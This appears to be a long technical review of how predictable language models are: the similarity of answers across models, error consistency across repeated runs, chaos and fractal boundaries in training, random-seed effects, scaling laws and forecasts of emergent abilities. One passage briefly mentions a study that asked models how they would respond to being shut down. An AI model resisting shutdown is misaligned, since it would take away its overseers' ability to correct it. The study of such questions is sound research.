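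Models often give similar answers even when a request has no single correct answer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) had 25 models answer 100 open-ended requests from real users, 50 times each. They converted every answer into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning and measured how similar the lists were, on a scale where 1 means the lists point in the same direction and unrelated texts score close to 0. In 79 per cent of cases, a model's answers to one request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. When asked for a motto for a page about success and wealth, two models from the Qwen family both wrote "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself".

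Two answers can score above 0.8 for similarity and still express different ideas. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) point out that answers to the same request share a topic and a format even when their ideas differ. They selected pairs of answers that responded to the same request with different ideas, and between 20 and 32 per cent of these pairs scored above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' pairs did so two to three times as often, so shared topic and format do not explain all of the similarity. But nobody in this dispute has measured how alike people's answers to the same requests would be, and without that comparison we cannot say that the models are unusually repetitive.

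The best-known example from *Artificial Hivemind* is a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues sorted the answers into two groups, a large one comparing time to a river and a smaller one comparing it to a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the test with 15 newer models and had a language model label each comparison. Of 750 answers, 80.5 per cent used the river. The weaver appeared in 13.6 per cent, behind the sculptor and the pickpocket, so the two groups described these answers poorly. Many answers offered several metaphors, but among the 617 that gave only one, the river's share was 85.1 per cent.

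Applied to metaphors instead of tokens, the entropy formula gives an effective number of 1.86 for those 617 answers. The effective number of texts can reach 10^17 while the effective number of ideas stays below two. Time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried, so most requests probably allow somewhat more ideas. The researchers also found that changing the prompt reliably increased the variety, which suggests that the models can still produce the rarer ideas.

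### Do repeated runs fail in the same way?

Agreement between runs is reassuring only if the shared answer is right. A model that makes the same mistake every time is predictable but wrong, and one that makes a different mistake each time is unreliable in another way. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separate the two with a standard formula from statistics:

error = bias² + variance.

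Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the correct one, and variance is how widely individual runs scatter around that average. The researchers call variance's share of the error "error-incoherence". It ranges from 0, when every run goes wrong in the same way, to 1, when the errors have no consistent direction.

They applied this to agents, systems in which a model works through a task in steps, using software tools and seeing the result of each action before taking the next. In the SWE-bench test, an agent has to fix a reported fault in a real program, and automatic checks then pass or fail the repair. Suppose an agent passes one of these checks in 70 per cent of its runs, and a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0. Its average is 0.7, 0.3 short of the target, so bias² is 0.09. The variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The two add up to 0.30, the failure rate, and the error-incoherence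 is 0.21/0.30, or 70 per cent.

For a single check, this always equals the pass rate. If the pass rate is p, the error is 1 − p and the variance is p(1 − p), so the variance divided by the error is p. Over a whole set of checks, the measure is in effect the chance that a second run will pass a check that the first run failed. That is less dramatic than "incoherence" suggests, but it is useful for deciding whether to try again.

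Hägele and colleagues ran each task at least 30 times. Besides testing coding agents, they gave models multiple-choice questions in science and general knowledge, as well as questions about safety, such as how a model would respond to being shut down. The main models were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, which were current in the summer of 2025.

In every setting, error-incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning or the number of actions. Difficulty might explain this, since harder questions take longer. To check, the researchers split the attempts at each science question and each coding task into a longer and a shorter half. The longer attempts were substantially more incoherent but succeeded about as often.

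Model size had no such consistent effect. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions but slightly less consistent errors on the hardest ones, though the latter trend was noisy. In an artificial task, the researchers trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Bigger models reduced their bias much faster than their variance, meaning that they learned to aim for the lowest point sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

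Averaging several answers reduces the scatter. With o4-mini on the science questions, the variance was inversely proportional to the number of answers averaged, and the bias stayed the same. An agent often can't do this because its actions change the world. For example, it can't average several versions of an email after sending one.

Critics mostly questioned what the measure means. In *Anthropic's hot mess paper overstates its case* (2026), RobertM objects that it ignores how often a model fails. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 makes hardly any errors, yet it counts as almost completely incoherent. A broken program that always prints the same wrong answer counts as perfectly coherent. He also argues that in most of the experiments larger models were no less coherent than smaller ones. A commenter added that random behaviour can be the best strategy. For example,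 a perfect player of rock, paper, scissors chooses unpredictably and would be marked down for it under this measure.

The researchers accepted some of this criticism. They agreed that "coherence" had caused confusion, suggested the narrower phrase "cross-sample error-consistency", and revised their summary. They stood by their result on length, which they consider much more robust than their findings on size. Their larger conclusion, that future AI systems are more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to consistently pursue a wrong goal, goes well beyond tests with known right answers.

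*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* also questions the result on length. Perhaps a short argument can make only one or two options in a multiple-choice question look plausible, while a long one can do so for any of them. Answers from longer attempts would then vary more because of the questions, whichever model answered them. Comparing attempts at the same question doesn't rule this out.

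The correlation holds even if that objection about its cause is right. For the coding agents, a check that fails after a long series of actions is more likely to pass on another run than one that fails after a short series. A programmer can take advantage of this by restoring the original files, running the agent again and keeping the version that passes, but someone whose agent has already paid the wrong supplier can't go back to the branch point.

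## Does training the same network twice produce the same model?

Two training runs with the same design and data usually produce models with nearly the same loss and average test scores. But the models' weights differ, and so do many of their answers to individual questions.

The runs differ because the software picks the starting weights and the order of the training examples at random. A number called the random seed fixes these choices, so a new seed changes both. Two runs with the same seed can still produce different models if the hardware rounds its sums differently.

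### Changing a single weight

To measure how sensitive training itself is, researchers have to take the chance out of it. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, did this mainly with a 20-layer network that sorts small photographs into ten categories. The experiment had four steps:

1. They trained a network up to a chosen moment, which could be the very beginning.
2. They made two copies and added a little noise to the weights of one.
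3. They trained both copies to the end with the same examples in the same order, on hardware set to give repeatable results.
4. They compared the finished networks.

When they left both copies alone, the finished networks were exactly identical, so any difference in the other trials came from the added noise.

Accuracy reveals little here, because the networks all ended up classifying 88 to 90 per cent of new photographs correctly. The researchers instead asked what happens when the two sets of weights are blended. If θ and θ′ are the weights of the finished networks and L is the loss on the training data, the loss barrier is

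B = max [ L(αθ + (1 − α)θ′) − αL(θ) − (1 − α)L(θ′) ],

where the maximum runs over all α between 0 and 1. Suppose both networks have a loss of 0.13, and the worst blend of the two has a loss of 1.13. The barrier is then 1. If we picture the loss as the height of a landscape and the weights as a position in it, the barrier is the height of the ridge between two valleys. Two networks with no barrier between them lie in the same valley, and developers can average their weights and still get a working network.

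At the start of training, changing one weight in about a million was enough to put the copies in different valleys. That change was smaller than the noise ordinary hardware introduces. But just 0.5 per cent of the way through training, or about 125 steps out of 25,000, the same small changes produced much lower barriers. After half the training, only noise about a tenth the size of the original weights produced a barrier.

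The barriers did not shrink when Kwok and colleagues rearranged the neurons of one copy to match the other as closely as they could. They tested this because swapping two neurons along with their connections changes the list of weights without changing what the network computes, so the barriers might have come only from differences in neuron order. The networks' internal responses to the same photographs also differed more where the barriers were higher, which suggests that the copies had learned somewhat different functions.

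Sensitivity depended on the network's design and the training schedule. A wider network with fewer layers was less sensitive. The original network also became less sensitive when the researchers extended the warm-up, the opening period in which the training steps grow to full size, from 2 to 20 per cent of training. Combining the two reduced sensitivity more than either did alone, but changes made at the very start of training still left a barrier.

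Small changes usually have much less effect on networks that have already learned something. In one test, researchers took a larger network trained on 100 categories of photographs and retrained it on ten others. With noise of up to 1 per cent of the original weights, the measured barrier between the two copies was zero to two decimal places. Their weights still ended up far apart, by almost the same distance whether the noise was 1 per cent or a thousand times smaller, so the copies had reached different points in the same wide region of low loss.

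More pre-training doesn't always make a model more stable. When Kwok and colleagues retrained BERT, an early language model, on five language tasks, the version with the longest pre-training had the highest barriers on two of them. Longer pre-training also made OLMo, a text generator with a billion parameters, less stable when they retrained it on school mathematics problems. They speculate that a model can fit its original data so closely that it becomes brittle, but they did not test this explanation.

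### Do the copies separate exponentially?

Kwok and colleagues found that neither the distance between the copies' weights nor the barrier grew exponentially over training. Despite the name "butterfly effect", this counts against calling the process chaotic in the textbook sense.

It doesn't quite rule out a short burst of chaos. The distances followed almost the same curve whether the original change was large or small, so the size of the change must have stopped mattering early on. A few dozen steps of very fast growth could have that effect and barely show on a graph of 25,000 steps.

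A burst like this does occur in simpler networks. In *Leveraging chaotic transients in the training of artificial neural networks*, Jiménez-González, Soriano and Lacasa (2025) trained a network with one layer of 64 neurons to read handwritten digits. They used the whole training set at every step, to remove the randomness of drawing batches, and set the learning rate (η in the formula for a training step) unusually high. Copies whose starting weights differed by at most 0.00000001 separated exponentially for about 30 steps, then the distance levelled off. The average Lyapunov exponent during the separation was about 0.68, which means the gap nearly doubled at each step.

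At low learning rates, small differences in starting position did not grow exponentially. The network reached 90 per cent accuracy in the fewest steps at a learning rate of about 7.5, close to the point where almost every starting position produced chaos. Some early chaos seems to help the network explore.

*Gradient Descent with Large Step Sizes* (2025) describes a similar change in a three-layer network. The overall size of the final weights and the curvature of the loss around them varied smoothly over a range of learning rates, so a researcher could predict the result at one rate from the results at nearby rates. At higher rates, both became erratic.

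These small experiments show that training can be chaotic, at least briefly, when the steps are large. They are a weak guide to training language models, because that process uses random batches and a changing learning rate. Farid points out that textbook results about systems with fixed rules apply only loosely to such a process.

### The edge of stability

The learning rate matters because a step that is too long overshoots. Imagine a network with a single weight x and a loss shaped like a bowl, L = ½ax², where a is the curvature. The slope at x is ax, so one training step changes the weight to

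x − ηax = (1 − ηa)x.

The bottom of the bowl is at zero. If ηa is between 1 and 2, each step takes the weight across the bottom but leaves it closer than before. If ηa is greater than 2, each step leaves it further away. Training therefore remains stable only if the curvature a is below 2/η.

With a curvature of 20, a learning rate of 0.09 multiplies the weight by −0.8 at each step, so after 20 steps its distance from the bottom is about 1 per cent of what it was at the start. A learning rate of 0.11 multiplies the weight by −1.2 at each step, so after 20 steps it is 38 times as far away as at the start.

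A real network has a different curvature in each direction, and researchers call the largest the sharpness. By the calculation above, the sharpness should stay below 2/η for training to work. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues found in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) that training pushes the sharpness up to this limit and then keeps it there. When they trained one image network with steps so short that the limit never came into play, its sharpness rose from 6.3 to more than 2,200.

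At a learning rate of 0.01, the limit is 200. When another network's sharpness reached that value, the weights began to swing back and forth in the most curved direction, a little further each time. After about 215 steps, the swings were wide enough to make the loss spike. They would have kept growing if the loss surface were a perfect bowl, but in the network the loss soon resumed its fall, with many small ups and downs, and the sharpness hovered at or just above the limit. In a similar run, lowering the learning rate raised the limit from 200 to 300, and the sharpness climbed to the new value.

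So one property of training is easy to predict even where the standard theory breaks down. Anyone who knows the learning rate knows roughly where the sharpness will settle, across many designs of network. (Theorists have since found equations for the average path through the swings.)

The rule holds only when every step uses the whole training set, which almost nobody does. With random batches, the curvature varies from batch to batch, and the limit is no longer simply 2/η. Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, looked for the equivalent limit in language models with 43 million to 787 million parameters. At more than 3,000 saved stages of over 100 training runs, they replaced the true loss with a bowl-shaped approximation and simulated further training at various learning rates.

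At many stages of training, the simulation remained stable up to about the learning rate in use and diverged just above it. In one example, a rate 20 per cent higher made it diverge. But training moved away from this limit when the learning rate became very low, as it usually does towards the end of a run, and with small batches it did not reach the limit after the early phase.

Training can be at the edge without being about to fail. The calculation assumes that the loss is a perfect bowl, but the real loss changes shape as the weights move. Runs with much too high a learning rate went far past the edge. In one set of these runs, the simulation diverged at only about a tenth of the learning rate in use, while real training ended with a higher final loss.

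### The boundary between success and failure

At some learning rate, training breaks down and the loss grows without limit. *The boundary of neural network trainability is fractal* (Sohl-Dickstein, 2024) maps where this happens in a network small enough to train millions of times. The network had 272 weights and one hidden layer of 16 neurons. In the basic version, it trained on 272 random examples for 500 to 1,000 steps, with a separate learning rate for each of its two layers.

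He trained the network at every point on a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 combinations of the two rates, nearly 17 million runs, and coloured each point according to whether training succeeded. He then doubled the magnification at the boundary between success and failure about 50 times. New detail kept appearing over more than ten powers of ten, until the computer's numerical precision ran out. The same thing happened in five variations, including one with random batches and one with a single training example.

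Such a boundary is a fractal, like the edge of the Mandelbrot set, which comes from repeating a short formula. A smooth line has a dimension of 1 and a filled area has a dimension of 2. *Mapping the Edge of Chaos* (2025) reports that Sohl-Dickstein's boundaries had dimensions between 1.17 and 1.98. Near such a boundary, a developer can't assume that a setting will work just because settings on both sides of it do.

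Fractal boundaries can arise without a complex network. *Complex fractal trainability boundary can arise from trivial non-convexity* (2024) reports them for simple loss functions with added ripples, even with only one adjustable number, once the ripples are strong enough that the function is no longer bowl-shaped. *Mapping the Edge of Chaos* also reports fractal-like boundaries in the type of network that chatbots use.

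Most settings are not near the boundary, and small changes to them have no such dramatic effect. Sohl-Dickstein also chose by hand which regions to magnify, and expects some of the boundary to be smooth. For example, when the first layer's learning rate is close to zero, only the second layer learns, and its behaviour follows a known formula. But the best settings are often close to the boundary, so a developer who tunes for speed may reach it.

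### What repeats across seeds

Developers normally use settings that work and want to know how much the seed matters with those settings. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared 50 training runs of small language models, ten at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Within each size, the runs differed only in their starting weights and in how the training text was divided into batches.

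Accuracy on the tests was generally consistent between seeds, and the models went through the same stages of learning at similar times. The researchers divided each run into phases using statistics of the weights, such as their size and spread. Models with 160 million parameters moved from the second phase to the third after about 18,000 of 143,000 steps, with a standard deviation of only 800 steps.

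The models' internal representations also held similar information. Van der Wal and colleagues trained simple programs to identify features such as a word's part of speech or a text's topic from the models' hidden states, and these programs did about equally well whatever the seed. The models may still have stored the information in different ways, since each program was trained on only one model.

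Individual answers varied much more. To measure agreement between two models on multiple-choice questions, the researchers used Cohen's kappa,

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by luck. From about step 10,000 to the end of training, κ stayed around 0.5. If chance agreement is 25 per cent, as it would be for answers spread evenly over four options, this means that two models chose the same answer to about 62 per cent of the questions.

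More capable models should agree more often, if only because they make fewer mistakes. Two models that each answer 95 per cent of questions correctly must agree on at least 90 per cent of them. On harder questions, the random seed can still matter a lot, and it sometimes determines whether a model develops a capability.

Two of the 50 runs went wrong, both among the ten at the largest size, 410 million parameters. They were the only runs with loss spikes, and their accuracy dropped suddenly and ended well below that of the other eight. Ten runs are too few to tell whether larger models fail more often, and even the largest size is very small by current standards. Van der Wal and colleagues mention ten runs by Madaan and colleagues with 7 billion parameters each, but the saved stages of those runs were not public.

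In the two failed runs, statistics of the weights departed from the normal pattern long before the test scores fell, and the researchers could recognise the pattern using only what they had learned from smaller models. But they could see this clearly only in hindsight. To predict a run's final score reliably, they needed data from at least 120,000 of its 143,000 steps, by which time a developer would have used more than 80 per cent of the planned computation.

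## What can be forecast from a model's size and training, and where do the forecasts fail?

A developer planning a large training run can first train a series of much smaller models, fit a curve to their results and extend it to the planned size. This works well for the loss, or prediction error. It is much less reliable for particular skills, such as arithmetic or answering exam questions, and researchers disagree about why.

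### A formula for the loss

Researchers call such a curve a scaling law. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted the best-known one to more than 400 language models, which had between 70 million and 16 billion parameters and had learned from 5 billion to 500 billion tokens of text. Their formula is

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where L is the final loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The other letters are constants, which fitting software adjusts until the formula matches the measured losses as closely as possible.

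E is the loss of an ideal predictor, which isn't zero because nobody can know for certain how a sentence will continue. A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and it shrinks as N grows. B/D^β is the extra loss from training for a limited number of steps on a limited sample of text.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, refitted the formula and obtained

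L = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2,085/D^0.366.

On this fit, no model trained in this way could get below a loss of 1.82, which is equivalent to an even choice among about six tokens. Halving the second term takes about seven times as many parameters, and halving the third takes nearly seven times as much text, so each improvement requires far more parameters or text than the last.

A training run takes roughly 6ND arithmetic operations, where N is the number of parameters in the model and D is the number of tokens of text it trains on. Researchers call this total compute. With fixed compute, a larger model must therefore learn from less text. Kaplan and colleagues suggested in 2020 that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that both should grow equally, by about 3.2 times. Hoffmann's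 team attributed the disagreement partly to Kaplan's team lowering the learning rate on the same long schedule in every run of its small models. Losses measured partway through those runs made training on less text look less effective than it was.

Hoffmann and colleagues tested their conclusion against Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens. They calculated that it was about four times too large for the compute used to train it. They used the same amount of compute to train Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and learned from 1.4 trillion tokens, and it beat Gopher on a wide range of tests. With the refitted constants, the formula gives a loss of about 2.00 for Gopher and 1.97 for Chinchilla. The difference in loss is small, but Chinchilla's accuracy on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, was more than seven percentage points higher.

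(Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter is best only for getting the lowest loss from a fixed training budget. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes, developers may deliberately train a small model on far more text, because a small model is cheaper to run.)

### The forecast of GPT-4's loss

The most famous success is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). The company used a simpler formula,

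L(C) = aC^b + c,

where C is the compute, c is the loss that remains however large C becomes, and b is negative. It fitted the three constants to models that had used at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It made the forecast shortly after the large run began, without using any partial results. OpenAI then measured GPT-4's final loss on its own program code, which it had kept out of the training data, and reported that the forecast was highly accurate. It showed this in a graph but published neither the size of the error nor GPT-4's size and compute, so outsiders can't check the claim in detail.

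OpenAI predicted this result by measuring smaller networks that it had trained in the same way and extending the trend, not by deriving it from GPT-4's design. The forecast depended on the large run behaving like the small ones, and OpenAI had spent much of the project developing training methods that made this likely. Theorists have proposed explanations for why the loss follows such curves, but the forecast didn't rely on them.

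OpenAI also forecast GPT-4's performance on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. A model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that work. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. It then extended the trend in the logarithm of the pass rate from models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute to GPT-4 itself. The forecast was very accurate for the third-easiest group and almost as good for most of the others. The main exception was the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than forecast.

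Extending a trend can also get the direction of change wrong. On Hindsight Neglect, a task that asks whether a bet was wise given the odds rather than the outcome, larger models had been doing worse than smaller ones, but GPT-4 reversed that trend. OpenAI acknowledged that some capabilities remained hard to predict.

### Many curves through the same points

Even for the loss, a curve that fits small models well may predict much larger ones poorly. The original constants in the formula for L(N, D) were also wrong. Besiroglu and colleagues discovered this by reconstructing 240 of the data points from the positions and colours of dots in a published graph. The fitting software had stopped too early, as one of the original researchers later confirmed. The original paper also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the third term by about 13 per cent for a training set of 100 billion tokens.

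The flawed fit implied that developers should use about 70 tokens per parameter, whereas the corrected fit agrees with the 20 that Chinchilla used. The early stop also made the constants look far more certain than they were. Hoffmann and colleagues would have needed about 600,000 training runs to justify the range they gave for one exponent, 0.454 to 0.455. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) re-examined the graph and also found that the range should be over forty times wider. These corrections did not change the main advice, which was to increase model size and training text together.

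Forecasts far beyond the data are less reliable. The lowest possible loss is 1.69 with the original constants and 1.82 with the corrected ones. A developer aiming for 1.80 could therefore reach it with enough compute if the original figure is right, but not if the corrected one is. The corrected figure has a standard error of 0.03, so even the better fit can't show whether 1.80 is reachable.

In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) examined this problem in four published series of models. They fitted the formula in the standard way, searched for other constants that matched the data at least as well, and extended the resulting curves to 300 times the compute of the largest model in each series. The most pessimistic curve implied that reaching the same loss would take 14 to 146 times as much compute as the most optimistic curve did, depending on the series.

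Some of this spread came from poor fitting, since the standard method's errors were 2 to 180 per cent above the lowest achievable. But better fitting doesn't always solve the problem. On artificial data, two curves with errors within 1 per cent of the minimum still differed by a factor of about 75. Mlodozeniec and Frei therefore propose calculating the range of forecasts from all the nearly best curves, and provide an algorithm guaranteed to cover it.

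These factors are so large partly because the curve is nearly flat at high compute, where a tiny difference in loss corresponds to an enormous difference in compute. Forecasting the loss for a given amount of compute is therefore much safer than forecasting the compute needed to reach a given loss.

### Do new abilities appear suddenly?

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues drew attention to skills that seem to break the smooth trend. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and argued that nobody could predict such an ability simply by extrapolating the performance of smaller models.

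A year later, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes their claim that "nonlinear or discontinuous metrics produce seemingly emergent abilities", while continuous metrics show smooth, predictable change.

Suppose the correct answer to a question is ten tokens long, and a model earns a point only if it gets every token right. If it gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, its chance of earning the point is p^10. The table shows this chance for five models, along with their loss per token, −ln p.

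| Chance of getting a token right | Loss per token | Chance of a fully correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 90% |

Between the second model and the fourth, the accuracy on single tokens rises by less than a fifth, but the share of correct answers rises more than fivefold. On a test of 100 questions, the first model would probably score zero, and a researcher who recorded only the final scores would think the skill appeared suddenly in later models. They could have predicted the improvement by tracking the accuracy per token and raising it to the tenth power. OpenAI's HumanEval forecast used a similar method. In this example, the negative logarithm of the final score is exactly ten times the loss per token, so it changes just as smoothly.

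The jump still matters to a user who needs the whole answer, because a model that goes from 11 to 60 per cent has become useful for something it could rarely do before. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) discusses whether an ability should count as emergent if it is abrupt on one measure and gradual on another. For forecasting, the label matters less than whether anyone was tracking the gradual measure early enough to anticipate the jump.

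Changing the score doesn't remove every jump. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) report, citing the 2023 critique, that 8 per cent of the most abrupt tasks in BIG-bench, a large collection of tests, remained abrupt. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) used MMLU and a similar Chinese test to compare models at different stages of training. Performance began to improve only once the loss had dropped below a certain level, whether they measured it by accuracy or by either of two continuous measures.

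*Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) gives a clearer example, though an artificial one. It describes a retrieval problem that a network cannot solve at a given difficulty without a minimum number of layers. A network with too few layers lacks the ability, no matter how lenient the scoring is. So some thresholds are real, but a jump in a test score is only weak evidence of one.

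### How multiple-choice scores lose their link to the loss

Scores on multiple-choice tests are hard to forecast, even though the model only has to pick one of a few options. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) explain why. The loss depends only on the probability the model gives to the correct text, but the score also depends on the probabilities it gives to the wrong options.

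A small model might give the correct option a probability of 2 per cent and the best wrong option 1 per cent, with the rest going to text that isn't among the options. It would answer correctly. A larger model might give them 4 and 5 per cent. Its loss on the correct answer would be lower, at 3.2 rather than 3.9, but it would get the question wrong. In the researchers' own example, a model gives the correct option a probability of 0.4 on a question with four options. The model is right if the remaining 0.6 is spread evenly over the other three, but wrong if it all goes to one of them.

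Schaeffer and colleagues calculated how closely results on each question correlated with compute, using five model families and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the correlation between compute and the logarithm of the correct option's probability was above 0.75 for about 90 per cent of questions. When they divided that probability by the total probability of all the options, only 40 per cent of questions had a correlation that high. Scoring each answer as right or wrong weakened the correlation further.

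Using a continuous score did not fix the problem. The Brier score adds up the squared errors in the probabilities of all the options, so it still depends on the wrong ones. This also weakens part of the case made by Du and colleagues, because the Brier score was one of their two continuous measures, and a jump in it could come from changes in the probabilities of the wrong options.

These fluctuations also don't cancel out over many questions, as random errors would. Moving probability from one wrong option to another may or may not change the answer, depending on how close each option's probability was to that of the correct one. A forecaster would have to predict the probability of every wrong option on every question. That may be possible because the probabilities of correct and incorrect options tend to rise together as compute grows, though the probabilities of the wrong options varied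 by several orders of magnitude for any given probability of the correct one.

### How many tasks follow a predictable trend?

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from a 2024 study by Gadre and colleagues to count how many showed a steady relationship between loss and test score. Eighteen tasks, or 39 per cent, did. In the other 28, scores got worse as the loss improved, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, scattered widely or showed no trend.

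The count describes one set of models and tests, so it isn't an estimate for all tasks. But the tests were standard ones, such as answering yes-or-no questions about a passage, and the researchers did not have to search for obscure failures.

Even a clear trend can depend on a seemingly minor choice, such as which text researchers use to measure loss. To compare models trained on different collections of text, they must measure the models' losses on some common text. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two collections, C4 and RedPajama, using either web text or program code as the common text. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible ending, the two kinds of model followed the same curve when the researchers used web text, but the C4 models seemed much better when they used code. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation, the RedPajama models looked better with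 web text and the C4 models looked better with code.

A likely reason is that RedPajama contains program code and C4 contains very little. A RedPajama model can therefore reach a low loss on code without being especially good at English. Forecasters have to choose which loss measurement to use before they know which one suits the task.

How researchers set up a test can matter as much. Ten of the tasks also appear in a 2025 study by Magnusson and colleagues, and Lourie and colleagues show three whose trends differ noticeably between the two studies. On CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday knowledge, scores followed a clean curve in the 2025 study but rose and fell in the earlier one, which offered fewer answer choices. On BoolQ, the yes-or-no test, the trend was visible in the earlier study but not in the 2025 study, because the 2025 models covered too narrow a range of losses.

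### When the seed decides

Most scaling curves use a single training run at each size. Random seeds barely affect the loss, as the repeated runs in the previous section showed, so one run is reasonable for forecasting the loss, but it can be seriously misleading for some skills.

Zhao and colleagues trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits, using 200 seeds at each size. The smallest models all failed. Above a minimum size, the runs split into those that had learned to add longer numbers and those that had not, with few in between. The share of successful runs then rose gradually with model size.

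Random variation between training runs can make a gradual change look sudden. Suppose the chance that a run learns a skill is 20 per cent at one model size and 40, 60 and 80 per cent at the next three. A developer who trains one model of each size might see two failures followed by two successes and conclude that the skill appears at the third size. With other random seeds, the skill might seem to appear at the first size or the fourth, or to appear at one size and disappear at the next.

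The researchers couldn't afford to train large models hundreds of times, so they approximated this with existing ones. They replaced the top attention layer and the output layer of Qwen2.5 models with random weights, then trained the models further on a mixture of news and MMLU questions, using 80 different random starts for each mixture. When a tenth of the mixture was MMLU, the models with 500 million parameters split into a group that scored almost nothing and a group that scored 25 per cent or more. Guessing would score 25 per cent, so the main difference was whether a model had learned to answer in the required format. All the models with 1.5 billion parameters learned the format from the same mixture.

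In a third experiment, networks were trained to turn statements into questions. The training examples fitted two different rules, a correct one based on grammatical structure and a simpler one based on word order. Most six-layer networks scored 100 per cent on sentences where the rules give different answers, but some scored zero because they had learned the word-order rule and applied it consistently.

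The two groups remained visible when Zhao and colleagues measured loss on the task instead of accuracy, so all-or-nothing scoring can't fully explain them. But the ordinary training loss formed a single smooth cluster. Two models can therefore have nearly the same training loss when only one of them has the skill, and a curve based on that loss alone can't distinguish them. A forecaster can at best estimate how likely a run is to succeed and how well a successful run will do. A company that trains its largest model only once will see just one of the possible outcomes.

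### What changes inside a model when a skill appears?

In June 2026, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues looked for the cause in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*. They examined the small models from the *PolyPythias* comparison in the previous section, ten at each of five sizes. One task was to continue a repeated sequence. Given the numbers from 1 to 9 and then from 1 to 8, the model should produce 9. Every model at the two largest sizes learned to do this, but some of the smaller ones never did. Larger models also learned it earlier on average, though the timing varied with the seed.

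The probability of the correct token, a continuous measure, stayed very low for much of training and then rose sharply between one saved stage and the next. At the same time, there was a change in some of the model's attention heads, the units that determine which earlier tokens to draw information from. These heads had spread their attention almost evenly, but now one focused on the preceding token and another on the token to be copied.

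To test whether the new patterns caused the improvement, the researchers ran the model from just before the jump but forced selected heads to use the attention patterns from just after it, leaving everything else unchanged. Altering up to 16 heads recovered most of the missing performance, so the earlier model had mainly lacked the right attention patterns.

An artificial task suggests why this is hard to learn. The model saw 16 binary digits and had to produce 16 more, each determined by whether three particular input digits contained an odd or even number of 1s. The loss stayed level for long periods and dropped suddenly whenever the model found the right three digits for one of the outputs. When the researchers added a bonus to the attention scores for the right digits, the model learned the task smoothly and almost at once. With 32 digits and no bonus, models had still not learned most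 versions of the task after 10,000 steps. Models with more attention heads did better, perhaps because each head gives another chance to find the right pattern.

This is good evidence about how simple skills arise in small models. "Sudden" here means within 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, because the models were saved only every 1,000 steps for most of the run. Baherwani and colleagues caution that the skills were elementary and that all the models had fewer than a billion parameters. If larger models learn the same way, the overall loss could still fall smoothly, since it would average over many small jumps at different times.

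### Forecasting the scores themselves

Early attempts to forecast test scores drew a curve directly from a model's size, data or compute to its score, and the results were often noisy. Many newer methods first use compute to forecast a quantity that changes more smoothly, then convert that quantity into a score. According to Lourie and colleagues, researchers have used the ordinary loss, the loss on the task in question, and underlying skill levels inferred from other results. Models with the same loss tend to get similar scores even if they differ in size and in the amount of text they learned from. The conversion into a score is the weak point, because wrong answer options, a poorly chosen metric and the random seed can all affect it.

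*Retrospective on GPT-4 predictions* reviews an early forecast of this kind, made by an outsider before GPT-4's release. The forecaster estimated the model's loss and used it to predict a score of 79.4 per cent on MMLU. OpenAI reported 86.4 per cent. The previous record was 75.2 per cent, so the forecast correctly predicted a new record but only 4.2 points of the 11.2-point improvement. Some of the error may come from the loss estimate, since OpenAI had not published GPT-4's compute.

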